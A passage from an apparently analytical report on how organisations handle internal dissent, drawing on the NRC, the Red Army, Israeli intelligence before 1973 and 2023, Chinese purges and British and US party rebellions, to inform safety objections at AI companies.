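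NRC employees can file a "non-concurrence" before managers make a final decision, and they can use the differing professional opinions process to take a disagreement about an agency decision to the highest levels of management (NRC, 2014). According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a panel of three people reviews each differing professional opinion, ideally experts on the subject from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can stay anonymous by having a surrogate present the argument, and can appeal the outcome.

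This process would have suited Rocha better than an anonymous hotline, because he needed someone with technical knowledge who had to answer him, though it might have been too slow for a 16-day shuttle flight. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar process for a hypothetical government project to build AGI, and distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that have to resolve it. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy is closer to the first kind.

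Many NRC employees still seem wary of using the differing professional opinions process or non-concurrence. The agency's Office of the Inspector General found that staff worried about negative consequences if they used either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of the workforce said they would be willing to raise a safety concern through the differing professional opinions process, and 53% thought their colleagues wouldn't use non-concurrence. The Union is an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, but the figures come from surveys of the agency's own staff.

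Other answers were less bleak. In 2015, 68% agreed that they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 77% thought it was safe to speak up, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. So many people who felt free to speak would still have avoided the formal process. Some probably expected to settle things with a manager, as Boeing's employees did, which needn't be a sign of fear. But 20% had heard of someone in the past year who got a negative reaction after raising a differing view.

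There is little reliable evidence on what happens to people who use the process. Utility Dive reports that everyone who responded to a 2016 survey of users felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement, but the Union conceded that this result could reflect a single person's answers.

The NRC's advantage over Boeing is that it has long surveyed its whole workforce about fear of reprisal. Its Office of the Inspector General (2020) has worked with the same consultancy on these surveys for over 20 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* reports that in one earlier survey, 61% of staff believed that people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. In 2015 the figure was 64%, so about a third of staff still did not share that belief decades after the NRC introduced its dissent process.

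## Armies after purge and after defeat: the Soviet and Israeli cases

In 1937 and 1938, Joseph Stalin's secret police arrested thousands of Red Army officers. Soviet soldiers who had grown up near the worst of Stalin's terror seem to have been more obedient and to have shown less initiative. Israel's government instead appointed a commission of inquiry after Egypt and Syria surprised its army in 1973, and military intelligence then set up a unit to argue against its own assessments. The unit warned commanders about Hamas in September 2023, but nobody seems to have acted on the warning.

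The purge was a leader's attack on his own organisation. The 1973 war was both an outside threat and a safety crisis, since it showed that the army's warning system had failed. Neither closely resembles a struggle over a chief executive.

### Soldiers from terrorised places

The purge of the army was part of a much wider terror. Moscow gave each region a quota of people to execute or send to camps, and local NKVD (secret police) officials competed to exceed theirs. They chose victims so arbitrarily that many people thought the selection was random.

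Nobody surveyed Red Army officers about what they were afraid to say, and the best statistical evidence concerns ordinary soldiers. In *Fighting for Tyranny*, Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2024) used 106 million declassified personnel records to trace almost 12 million soldiers through the Second World War, and more than 2 million secret-police case files to count the pre-war arrests within 10 kilometres of each soldier's birthplace.

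The terror fell hardest on ethnic minorities, peasants and people in certain border areas, who might have fought differently anyway. To separate those differences from the effects of the terror, Rozenas and colleagues divided Russia into squares 25 kilometres across and compared soldiers from harshly treated places only with others born in the same square. In at least 87% of the squares, the locations of the arrests were consistent with chance.

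They also compared places on either side of regional borders. A village in a region with a zealous police chief could suffer far more than a similar village just across the border. The police had arrested about 47 more people near a typical birthplace on the harsher side, while farmland and distance to roads hardly differed between the two sides. The authorities had redrawn many of these borders shortly before the worst of the terror, which left little time for other differences to develop.

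The table below shows the estimated effect of being born in a place with 32 arrests nearby instead of none. The figures come from Rozenas and colleagues' 2022 manuscript.

| Outcome | Share of all soldiers | Effect, same square | Effect, regional borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | +1.8 points | +6.3 points |
| Missing, captured, deserted or punished | 25.6% | −0.4 points | −1.8 points |
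| Medal for bravery | 17.9% | −0.7 points | −3.1 points |

Soldiers from terrorised places were more likely to fight until death or injury and less likely to win a medal. The estimates for flight, in the middle row, are less certain because they are not statistically significant at the usual level.

When Rozenas and colleagues compared soldiers serving in the same unit in the same month, the gap in medals shrank to about 0.1 points and was no longer statistically significant, though the other two results held up. The gap might also reflect commanders denying medals to men they distrusted, although men from terrorised places were promoted as often as others, and commanders' files didn't record how many people the police had arrested around a soldier's birthplace.

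### Fear, alienation and initiative

Rozenas and colleagues explain these results with a model in which terror makes a soldier more afraid of being punished for doing less than his commanders order, but also less willing to fight for the state.

Let m be the effort he would make if he had never encountered the terror, r the amount of terror near his home, and A the effort his commanders order. Alienation lowers the effort he wants to make to m − αr, where α measures how strongly terror alienates him. If that is less than A, he chooses

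effort = (m − αr + δr × A) / (1 + δr)

where δ measures how strongly terror makes him expect punishment. The result is a weighted average of what he wants to do and what his commanders order, and the more he fears them, the more weight their order gets. A soldier who wants to do more than his orders require has no punishment to fear in this model, so his effort is simply m − αr.

Suppose commanders order an effort of 10, and α, δ and r are all 1. A reluctant soldier with m = 4 now wants to make an effort of only 3, but fear raises his effort to 6.5. The effort of a keen soldier with m = 14 drops to 13. The army therefore gets more effort from its reluctant soldiers and less from its keenest.

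Volunteering a safety objection is a bit like the keen soldier's extra effort, since both go beyond what the job requires. In the model, keen soldiers hold back because they care less about the cause. If employees stopped volunteering objections for that reason, protecting them from retaliation wouldn't bring the objections back. But soldiers might also hold back because they fear that anything unusual will attract attention, and in that case protection should help. We can't distinguish between these explanations by counting medals.

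The soldiers' experience also differs greatly from that of employees who see a colleague dismissed. The terror struck the soldiers' home areas before the war, and most of its victims there were not soldiers who had contradicted an officer. Medals are also a poor proxy for willingness to object, because the Red Army rewarded men for storming a position but could punish a man who argued that it wasn't worth storming. If terror reduced even the initiative that brought rewards, it probably also reduced initiative that risked punishment, but this is an inference.

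### Secret police at the front

Lyall and Zhukov (2025), in *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*, studied coercion during the war itself. NKVD officers served inside army divisions, where they could punish deserters without a military tribunal and commanded companies that patrolled behind the front to stop soldiers from retreating. Lyall and Zhukov followed 1,048 divisions month by month and compared each division's losses with the number of NKVD officers in it.

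Where the number of NKVD officers doubled, the share of troops reported missing fell by 1.4 percentage points and the share killed rose by 0.52 points. Lyall and Zhukov estimate that three more soldiers stayed and died for every two the NKVD deterred from fleeing. The share who won a medal fell by 0.34 points from an average of 16.4%, a relative drop of only about 2%, so the NKVD did little to suppress initiative.

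The NKVD sent more of its officers to units whose soldiers it expected to flee, which should make the officers' deterrent effect look smaller than it was. The effect on the estimate for medals is harder to judge, because commanders may have been reluctant to decorate soldiers the NKVD distrusted.

Lyall and Zhukov also compared two similar divisions that fought near Leningrad in the autumn of 1941. The 168th had 57 NKVD officers and the 90th had one. In October, prisoners made up 3.7% of the 168th's losses and 20.2% of the 90th's. More of the 90th's soldiers won medals (5% versus 1.8%), although many of them had fought bravely to escape.

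The general commanding the 168th repeatedly ordered counterattacks without first shelling the enemy, even when guns were available and his subordinates thought shelling was necessary. It isn't clear whether any of them told him so and were ignored, or whether they all kept quiet, which would make this a good example of silence with fatal consequences.

Other armies show a similar pattern. Across 526 battles between 1939 and 2011, armies that posted units behind their own troops to block retreat had fewer soldiers go missing but suffered more casualties. Countries that used such units won 27.8% of their wars, compared with 37.3% for those that didn't. But an army that is already losing has more reason to threaten its own soldiers, so the threats may not have caused the defeats.

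### Officers' candour after the purge

Historians of the Red Army mostly agree that the purge made its officers timid. Rozenas and colleagues quote David Glantz, who wrote that survivors of the terror were "paralyzed" and "afraid to display initiative". They also quote Richard Overy, who described the result as a triumph "of political conformity over military initiative".

These are broad judgements about an army that performed terribly in 1941. The purge could have contributed to that simply by removing experienced officers, without frightening anyone. It may also have removed many of the officers most inclined to argue. The survivors could then have objected less as a group even if none of them had become less willing to object.

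Lyall and Zhukov found that the presence of the NKVD during the war was associated with a larger drop in medals in units that had lost many officers to arrest between 1936 and 1938. The drop was not larger where soldiers came from areas of heavy terror. This suggests that what happened to colleagues in the same organisation matters more for initiative than what happened to neighbours, though it is one result among several that were less consistent.

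The army's own casualty reports are perhaps the best evidence that officers withheld bad news. According to a Russian defence official whom Rozenas and colleagues quote, officers reported more than five million soldiers as missing and only 100,000 as prisoners, when about 4.5 million had become prisoners. "Everyone knew this," he said. A more conservative estimate still implies that two-thirds of the missing were prisoners. Officers reported them as missing because they might have to answer for a surrender. An order of August 1941 had classed surrender as desertion and threatened the families of those who gave up, so officers probably misreported more because of this threat than because they remembered the purge.

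### What Israel changed after 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Some analysts in Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, had warned of war, but their warnings never reached the government. The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph blames Aman's rigid hierarchy, which let only the official view leave the organisation. Hanauer and Connell (2024) quote his account in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, their study of Israel's failure to foresee the Hamas attack 50 years later.

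The government appointed the Agranat Commission to investigate. Yoel Porat, who commanded the army's signals intelligence unit, told the commission that he had pressed the head of Aman, Eli Zeira, to activate secret listening devices in Egypt. Zeira had refused because he feared the Egyptians would discover them. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) reports that the commission sided with Porat over his superior and called failing to use a vital source when it is most needed "a serious professional failure".

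Hanauer and Connell credit the commission with recommending a "devil's advocate" unit inside Aman. The army calls it *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "on the contrary". Its staff look for weaknesses in the prevailing assessment and argue for a different one. They can send their papers directly to the most senior officials, so objections have a regular route to the top, as they do in NASA's dissent process. By 2023, however, the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists.

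### Warnings before 7 October 2023

Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, invaded southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. Most Israeli commanders had believed that Hamas wanted quiet and couldn't mount a large attack. Israel had obtained Hamas's invasion plan, which Israeli military intelligence (Aman) called "Jericho Wall", more than a year earlier, but officials considered it aspirational.

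Several people disagreed. The table lists some of the warnings that Hanauer and Connell collected, mainly from the Israeli press. Unit 8200 is Israel's signals intelligence unit, and the Gaza Division guarded the border under the army's Southern Command.

| Who gave the warning | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Border sentries, over several months | Their superiors | One commander threatened a sentry with court-martial if she kept talking "nonsense" |
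| Unit 8200 analyst, about July | A colonel in the Gaza Division | Brushed it off |
| Mid-ranking analysts, early September | Senior officers at Southern Command and the Gaza Division | The command's top intelligence officer said "It's not going to happen" |
| Head of the devil's advocate unit, 21–27 September | Senior military and political officials | None known |
| A Unit 8200 sergeant, shortly before the attack | The Gaza Division's intelligence chief and others | A lieutenant colonel found her warnings "imaginary" |

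Some of these warnings were specific. According to Lawfare, a Unit 8200 report on a Hamas exercise warned that the group was targeting kibbutzim and planned to take 200 to 250 hostages, close to the 251 it actually took.

The sentries were almost all young women in one of the army's least popular jobs, and several survivors believe that officers ignored them partly for that reason. They kept reporting what they saw, as their job required. The threat of a court-martial may have discouraged some from arguing about what the sightings meant, but there is no way to know how many.

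These cases came to attention after a disaster, when people were looking for warnings that had been right. To judge how unreasonable the officers were, we would need to know how many equally alarming warnings about Gaza had turned out to be wrong.

### Where the warnings stopped

Israel's reform did produce dissent. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the head of the unit made his case in two papers and at two meetings, one of them with the head of Aman. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. This account comes from a letter he wrote after the attack, but many officials had received the two papers and could have contradicted him.

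His warning still had limits. The headline of an interview that Hanauer and Connell cite suggests he had imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which would be much smaller than an invasion by thousands of fighters. Commanders who believed him might have strengthened the border and still been overwhelmed.

His colleagues also knew in advance what he would say, as happened with the officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside Lyndon Johnson's administration. People learn less from a warning they expected anyway, as an invented example shows. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 2% chance of a major attack in the next month. Because arguing is the job, a devil's advocate would warn of an attack 90% of the time when one is coming and 60% of the time when one isn't. That warning should raise the commander's estimate only to about 3%. An ordinary analyst might warn 30% of the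 time when an attack is coming and 3% of the time when one isn't, so the analyst's warning should raise the estimate from 2% to about 17%.

If these numbers are roughly right, the analysts and sentries had more persuasive warnings than the devil's advocate, but they couldn't get them to the top commanders. The Unit 8200 analyst's comparison of the exercises with "Jericho Wall" apparently never got past the Gaza Division. On 3 October, Unit 8200 briefed the head of Aman for 90 minutes without mentioning its own analysts' warnings about Gaza. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the army found its chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, knew nothing about the plan.

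Halevi might have listened to the analysts who had warned about an invasion. At 3:20 a.m. on the day of the attack, an aide phoned to tell him about suspicious signs from Gaza, but said intelligence officials were "unanimous" that nothing unusual was about to happen. According to Ilnai, Halevi wrote "Do not think this is nothing" at the top of a sheet of paper. He also asked Aman to review its information again more sceptically, which Hanauer and Connell call the first known request of its kind from a senior officer. But when he discussed the signs with other senior officers, none of those analysts was on the call, and the worries he wrote down were about a beach and a tunnel.

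The reform therefore had two weaknesses. The devil's advocate could reach senior leaders but didn't persuade them, while middle-ranking officers stopped the warnings of people who had seen the evidence. Warnings had also failed to get out of Aman in 1973, and a small unit for contrary opinions did nothing to stop middle-ranking officers from blocking them. Hanauer and Connell think that the unit's isolation made its analysis better but also easier to ignore, and they doubt that a larger staff would have helped. They recommend a formal channel to carry any analyst's dissent to senior officials, but concede that it wouldn't make those officials more receptive.

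Suppressed dissent is only one explanation for the surprise. Stein (2024) argues that leaders' worldviews and political priorities also contributed. Israel's government considered Iran, Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank more urgent than Gaza, and the army moved intelligence resources accordingly. Senior officials did warn of some dangers. War on the Rocks reports that in July 2023 the head of the domestic security service told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that "war is coming". Netanyahu's camp says he received no warning focused on Gaza.

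### Inquiries after the second surprise

The army has been fairly critical of itself. A panel led by a retired general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed 25 of the army's internal inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. In November 2025 the panel concluded that existing intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", according to JNS. All Israel News reports that the panel also found the earlier inquiries had not looked at flaws in the army's culture or at why critical information failed to reach the top. So after two years of investigating itself, the army had not properly examined what happened to its own dissenters' warnings.

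Halevi's successor as chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, then dismissed several senior officers and reprimanded others for the army's failure to protect civilians, according to DW. An officer who wants to avoid the same punishment could conclude that it is safer to pass warnings on, or that it is safer never to receive them in writing.

Another panel, under the retired general Roni Numa, began investigating how "Jericho Wall" was handled, but its mandate covers only military officials (Ynetnews, *'Jericho Wall'*). Zamir has said that full conclusions require an external inquiry, like the one after 1973 (Fabian, *Zamir urges 'external' probe into Oct. 7 failures*). Three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission, and critics warned that evidence would disappear and witnesses' memories would become confused (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7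 rampage?*). Porat was able to explain to an independent commission how his superior had overruled him, but the sentries and analysts of 2023 have mostly had to tell their stories to journalists.

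## Political parties after a leader survives a challenge

Party leaders often survive attempts to remove them, as Sam Altman did, and their critics' later behaviour is usually on record. British MPs keep their seats until the next election whatever their leader thinks of them, and they mostly went on rebelling. Communist officials in Russia and China depended on the leadership for their jobs and sometimes their freedom, and criticism became much more dangerous for them. Ten Republicans who voted to impeach Donald Trump were in between, because he couldn't dismiss them himself but they could lose their seats at the next election.

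### Lenin's ban on factions

In March 1921, sailors at the Kronstadt naval base rebelled against Russia's Bolshevik government. The party held its Tenth Congress during the revolt, after a winter in which members had argued openly about trade unions and formed rival groups. Lenin's side won the argument. On 16 March, the delegates adopted *On Party Unity* (1921), a resolution that ordered all groups with their own platform to dissolve immediately.

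The delegates justified this by the outside threat. They argued that counter-revolutionaries had exploited the party's disagreements at Kronstadt, so critics should remember that the party was "in the midst of enemy encirclement". Lenin's *Preliminary Draft Resolution Of The Tenth Congress Of The R.C.P* had also called unity particularly essential at that moment. But the delegates also described criticism of the party's shortcomings as "unquestionably necessary" and promised to publish more discussion pamphlets, so members could still complain as long as they did not organise with others who had the same complaint.

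That restriction matters a good deal if people wait for others to object before they do, as in Granovetter's model of crowds. Members who can't organise have trouble finding out how many others agree with them, and the leadership can deal with them one at a time.

The ban didn't end opposition at once. That August, Lenin tried to expel Alexander Shlyapnikov, who had led one of the banned groups, but expelling a Central Committee member required a two-thirds majority at a special meeting, and he narrowly failed to get it. Leon Trotsky and others still attacked the leadership in 1923, but their opponents could now condemn them for factionalism without answering their arguments, and the party expelled Trotsky in 1927. The ban lasted for decades, although the army had retaken Kronstadt within two days of the resolution.

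### Peng Dehuai at Lushan

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, which was meant to industrialise China and raise its harvests very quickly. Local officials competed to report enormous harvests. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces the record claimed for rice from 3,275 jin per mu in July 1958 to 60,437 in September. The second figure is about 450 tonnes per hectare, whereas a very good modern crop yields around 10.

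When the Chinese Communist Party's leaders met at Lushan in the summer of 1959, Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a long letter criticising the Great Leap Forward and the false reports. Peng and his allies soon lost their posts, and according to a participant's account in Time's *No Dissent*, the party branded the critics "rightist opportunists". That September, in *Speech At The Enlarged Session Of The Military Affairs Committee*, Mao (1959) turned the policy disagreement into a question of whether the critics had ever belonged, telling his audience that some comrades "hitherto have never been Marxists". The party later counted more than three million officials and members condemned in the campaign that followed.

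Peng's criticism is the closest of these party cases to safety dissent, though it's unclear how directly he warned of famine. According to Time, he and his supporters did give such warnings, but Fan and colleagues find no mention of famine in his letter. They could both be right, since he also spoke at the meeting.

Mao didn't assume that everyone who went along with him was a believer. In a speech defending the communes, printed in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, he estimated that about 30% of people were activists, 30% were passive and 40% "follow the stream".

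### Fear and the grain figures

The best county-level evidence concerns an earlier purge. In 1957 Mao invited open criticism of the party, got far more than he expected, and had the critics persecuted. The party officially labelled nearly half a million people "rightists". *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) compares the number of victims in each of 1,389 counties with what happened there during the Great Leap Forward. It counts grain collection as excessive if people were left with less than 165 kilograms each for the year, which is barely enough to live on.

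During the Great Leap Forward, excessive collection was 11 percentage points more likely in a county with 226 victims (the 75th percentile) than in one with 55 (the 25th percentile). The death rate in a famine year was also higher in the county with more victims, at about 28 per thousand compared with 26. Counties with more victims were also more likely to announce record crops in the People's Daily.

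Two earlier campaigns of repression, unrelated to grain policy, show no such link. This makes it less likely that the link arose because some counties were more brutal in general. It also suggests that officials had learned a specific lesson, since many victims of the 1957 purge had criticised the way the state took grain.

He and Wu then compared counties on either side of the front line in the civil war of the 1940s. Those that the Communists captured later had more purge victims, and more deaths in the famine. This comparison gives a much larger effect. If the number of victims rises from 55 to 226, the main estimate multiplies the death rate by

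(226/55)^0.054 ≈ 1.08

while the estimate from the old front line multiplies the 1960 death rate by

(226/55)^0.47 ≈ 1.94

The second estimate covers only the worst year in only 135 counties, so the two estimates needn't match. But one implies 8% more deaths and the other nearly twice as many, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The later-captured counties may also have kept more officials from the old regime, who had reason to prove their loyalty even without a purge.

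These Chinese officials not only kept quiet but also showed great initiative by exceeding their orders, whereas Soviet soldiers from terrorised places seem to have shown less initiative. A county official could prove his enthusiasm with a number, while other people suffered the consequences. The replacement of officials is probably not the main explanation, because the purge was often arbitrary and didn't increase turnover among county party secretaries.

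Fan and colleagues inferred who knew about the famine after Lushan by comparing central and provincial decisions about grain. The central government decided how much to take out of each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. Provincial officials were already sending more grain to the countryside in the worst-hit provinces in 1959, so they evidently knew. The central government didn't start favouring those provinces until 1961. It exported a record 4.16 million tons of grain in 1959. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 4 million people starved that year and about 10 million died in 1960.

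They argue that Peng's fate scared local officials into continuing to report high output and hide deaths. This is plausible, but officials were already lying before he fell. All 22 provinces for which they have figures exaggerated the 1958 harvest, by amounts ranging from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong. The purge may have stopped officials from correcting the figures, but it can't explain why they first inflated them.

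A few officials did report grain shortages to the central government in 1959, and it told them to find solutions themselves. Within months they were reporting that the problem was under control, although the famine had become worse. They may have stopped reporting shortages as much because it had brought no help as because they feared Peng's fate.

Ambition is another possible motive. A well-known 2011 article by James Kung and Shuo Chen linked heavy grain collection to officials' hopes of promotion, but the American Political Science Review's editors warned in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023) that errors made its core findings unreliable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) again found a link between political rank and grain collection, by comparing officials just above and below the cutoff for full membership of the Central Committee. If ambition did matter, fear wasn't the only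 reason for the flattering reports.

None of this research isolates the effect of the campaign after Lushan. The 1957 purge is better measured, and it targeted critics whom the leader had asked to speak.

### May, Johnson and the secret ballot

Conservative MPs in Britain can challenge their leader at little personal risk. Under the rules at the time, any of them could send a confidential letter to the chair of a backbench committee, who called a secret ballot once 15% of them had done so. According to Full Fact's *How does a leadership contest in the Conservative Party work?*, a leader who lost the ballot had to resign, and one who won could not face another for 12 months.

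Theresa May won a confidence vote among Conservative MPs by 200 to 117 on 12 December 2018 (Bush, 2018, *Theresa May survives vote of confidence in her leadership*). Before the vote, she promised her MPs that she wouldn't lead them into the next general election. On 15 January, 118 of them voted publicly against her Brexit deal, and Parliament rejected it by 432 votes to 202.

May's win did not restore discipline, but that doesn't show that the contest emboldened the rebels. Two days before the confidence ballot, she had already postponed the vote on her deal because she expected to lose heavily. The 117 MPs who voted against her leadership and the 118 Conservatives who later voted against her deal weren't necessarily the same people, though the two groups must have overlapped considerably. *Theresa May and the Conservative Party leadership confidence motion of 2018* (Roe-Crines, Heppell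 and Jeffery, 2021) found that MPs who opposed the deal or belonged to the European Research Group, a pro-Brexit faction, were more likely to vote against her leadership. Whether an MP had voted to leave the European Union made no difference by itself.

That study explains who opposed May, but not whether the contest changed anyone's later behaviour. To find that out, we would need quantitative research that follows the same MPs' rebellions before and after a leadership contest, and there seems to be little of it.

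The rebellion then shrank. In March, 75 Conservatives voted against the deal, but only 34 government MPs voted against the part of it that May brought back on 29 March, according to TheyWorkForYou (2019). Two days before that vote, she had offered to resign if the deal passed. Some rebels also feared that Britain might not leave at all. So over the ten weeks to 29 March, the number of dissenters fell by 71%, with no sign that the remaining critics had become afraid.

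The three leaders whom their own MPs voted on fared quite differently:

| Leader | MPs' vote (for–against) | Share against | Time until leader announced departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theresa May, December 2018 | 200–117 | 37% | Just over 5 months |
| Boris Johnson, June 2022 | 211–148 | 41% | 31 days |
| Jeremy Corbyn, June 2016 | 40–172 | 81% | About 3½ years |

Boris Johnson survived a confidence ballot in June 2022, which should have kept him safe from another until June 2023. But a month after the ballot, a scandal over his appointment of a government whip led dozens of ministers and aides to resign, most of them within about two days, and he announced his own resignation. The ballot probably made it easier for them to resign, because a minister considering it in July knew that 148 colleagues had voted against Johnson in June, even without knowing which ones.

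OpenAI's public staff letter, by contrast, hid how many people had doubts. The Conservatives' confidential letters also avoid Granovetter's problem, because an MP can register a complaint without waiting for others to go first, and nobody learns of it unless enough colleagues have done the same.

### How secure is a safe seat?

A rebel MP's job is secure only until the next election, although that can be long enough to affect a decision. In September 2019 Johnson, by then prime minister, expelled 21 Conservatives from the parliamentary party for voting to stop Britain leaving the European Union without a deal. They remained MPs, and he readmitted ten of them before the election that December. Those who ran against the Conservatives all lost.

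Dissent doesn't always require secrecy. Labour MPs have no binding ballot like the Conservatives', and many of those who wanted Keir Starmer to resign as prime minister in 2026 said so by name. Kenyon (2026), in *Tracked*, collected statements from 100 of them, about a quarter of the party's MPs. By 21 June, Starmer had to choose between stepping down and fighting Andy Burnham for the leadership, according to ABC News' *Starmer is on the precipice as pressure builds for the UK leader* (2026). He announced his resignation the next day (Green, 2026, *Live reaction from MPs and party figures as Starmer announces resignation*).

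However, criticising a leader is safer when they look likely to go, so the criticism of Starmer is weak evidence of how openly people will object to a leader who has just won.

### Corbyn, whom the members rescued

Jeremy Corbyn's case looks most like Altman's. In June 2016, Labour MPs passed a motion of no confidence in him by 172 votes to 40, after dozens had resigned from his team. The vote wasn't binding, and he refused to resign. That September, the party's members and supporters re-elected him with 62% of the vote. In both cases, people who worked closely with the leader tried to remove him, but support from a much larger group secured his position.

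The difference is that most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their board seats within days, while Corbyn's opponents remained in Parliament after his victory. In February 2017, 47 of them defied his instructions and voted against starting Britain's withdrawal from the European Union.

Labour then did unexpectedly well in the June 2017 election, gaining 30 seats, which made it harder to argue that Corbyn should go. Open attempts to replace him mostly stopped, and Owen Smith, who had run against him in 2016, joined his team. But Labour MPs still openly disagreed with him about Europe. About 50 rebelled over the European single market in the month of the election, and about 90 did so a year later.

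Some of the objectors still lost their positions or left the party. Corbyn dismissed three members of his team for joining the rebellion of June 2017. In March 2018 he dismissed Smith for calling for a second referendum on Brexit, which Labour was promising by the 2019 election. In February 2019 nine MPs left the party within a week, several of them citing antisemitism as well as Brexit. None of the nine remained in Parliament after that year's election.

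The Labour evidence supports treating objections to a leader separately from objections to a policy. Surveying OpenAI's staff only on whether they felt able to criticise Altman could miss a change in how freely they discussed a product release, or wrongly suggest one.

### Ten Republicans and their voters

On 13 January 2021, ten House Republicans voted to impeach Donald Trump over the attack on the US Capitol a week earlier, and 197 voted against. The Senate acquitted him. Only two of the ten won re-election in 2022. According to the Washington Examiner's *Final tally* (2022), four didn't run again and four lost primaries to challengers Trump had endorsed.

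Trump couldn't remove anyone from Congress himself, but he could endorse a rival and leave the decision to Republican voters. Tom Rice of South Carolina lost by 25 points, but Jaime Herrera Beutler of Washington lost by only half a point, so the punishment was far from automatic. Two members survived. Dan Newhouse beat a challenger Trump had endorsed. Trump endorsed no one against David Valadao, reportedly because the House Republican leader, Kevin McCarthy, had urged him to stay out of a marginal seat.

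Liz Cheney, then the third-ranking House Republican, was the best known of the ten who voted to impeach Trump. After losing her primary, she said she had won the previous one with 73% of the vote and "could easily have done the same again" by going along with Trump, according to KOAA's *What happened to the 10 House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump*.

House Republicans voted twice in 2021 on whether to keep Liz Cheney in the leadership. In February they kept her by 145 to 61 in a secret ballot. Only ten Republicans had voted to impeach Trump, so at least 135 of her 145 supporters had not. In May they removed her by voice vote. Secrecy may well have helped her in February, but she also spent the months between the votes contradicting Trump's claims about the 2020 election, and some colleagues had genuinely lost patience.

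The party suffered too, because Democrats won two of the four seats where Trump's candidates had ousted the incumbent. Valadao held on until November 2026, when he lost to a Democrat (CBS News, *House Republican David Valadao, who voted for Trump's impeachment, loses reelection*, 2026). He was one of five Republican incumbents whom California voters removed after the state redrew its districts (Miller, *5 races that changed the face of California's congressional delegation*, 2026), so his defeat is weak evidence about the consequences of dissent. Newhouse had chosen not to run.

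An employee's colleagues can play a similar role to these voters. A chief executive who would never fire a critic might still speak badly of one, and leave it to loyal staff to stop inviting that person to meetings.

### Rebels who want the job

Party rebels usually want power for themselves or their allies. Boris Johnson voted against Theresa May's Brexit deal twice, voted for it after she offered to resign, and succeeded her in July 2019. Most people who object that an AI model is unsafe have no prospect of becoming chief executive and would be satisfied if the company fixed the model.

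Safety objections should be easier for a leader to accept than a leadership challenge, because a leader can give way on a release date and keep the job. But a leader who has just survived a challenge may see a safety objection as another one, as Mao did when he took a letter about policy as a challenge to his position. Such suspicion may be reasonable, since a real rival might well use safety as an argument.

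MPs also have power that safety researchers lack. May needed a majority in Parliament, so 118 rebels could help block her deal whether or not she found them persuasive. Safety researchers can't vote down a product release, and many American employers can dismiss them without giving a reason. A safety officer with a fixed term, whom only the board could remove, would be in a position closer to an MP's.

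Secret ballots carry over to AI companies less well than secure jobs do. Almost every MP had enough information to judge May's leadership, but only three people might see a dangerous flaw in a model, and they shouldn't need to persuade 15% of the company before anyone looks into it. A board could learn from a confidential count that 50 engineers oppose a release, but it would still need someone to explain what is wrong with the model.
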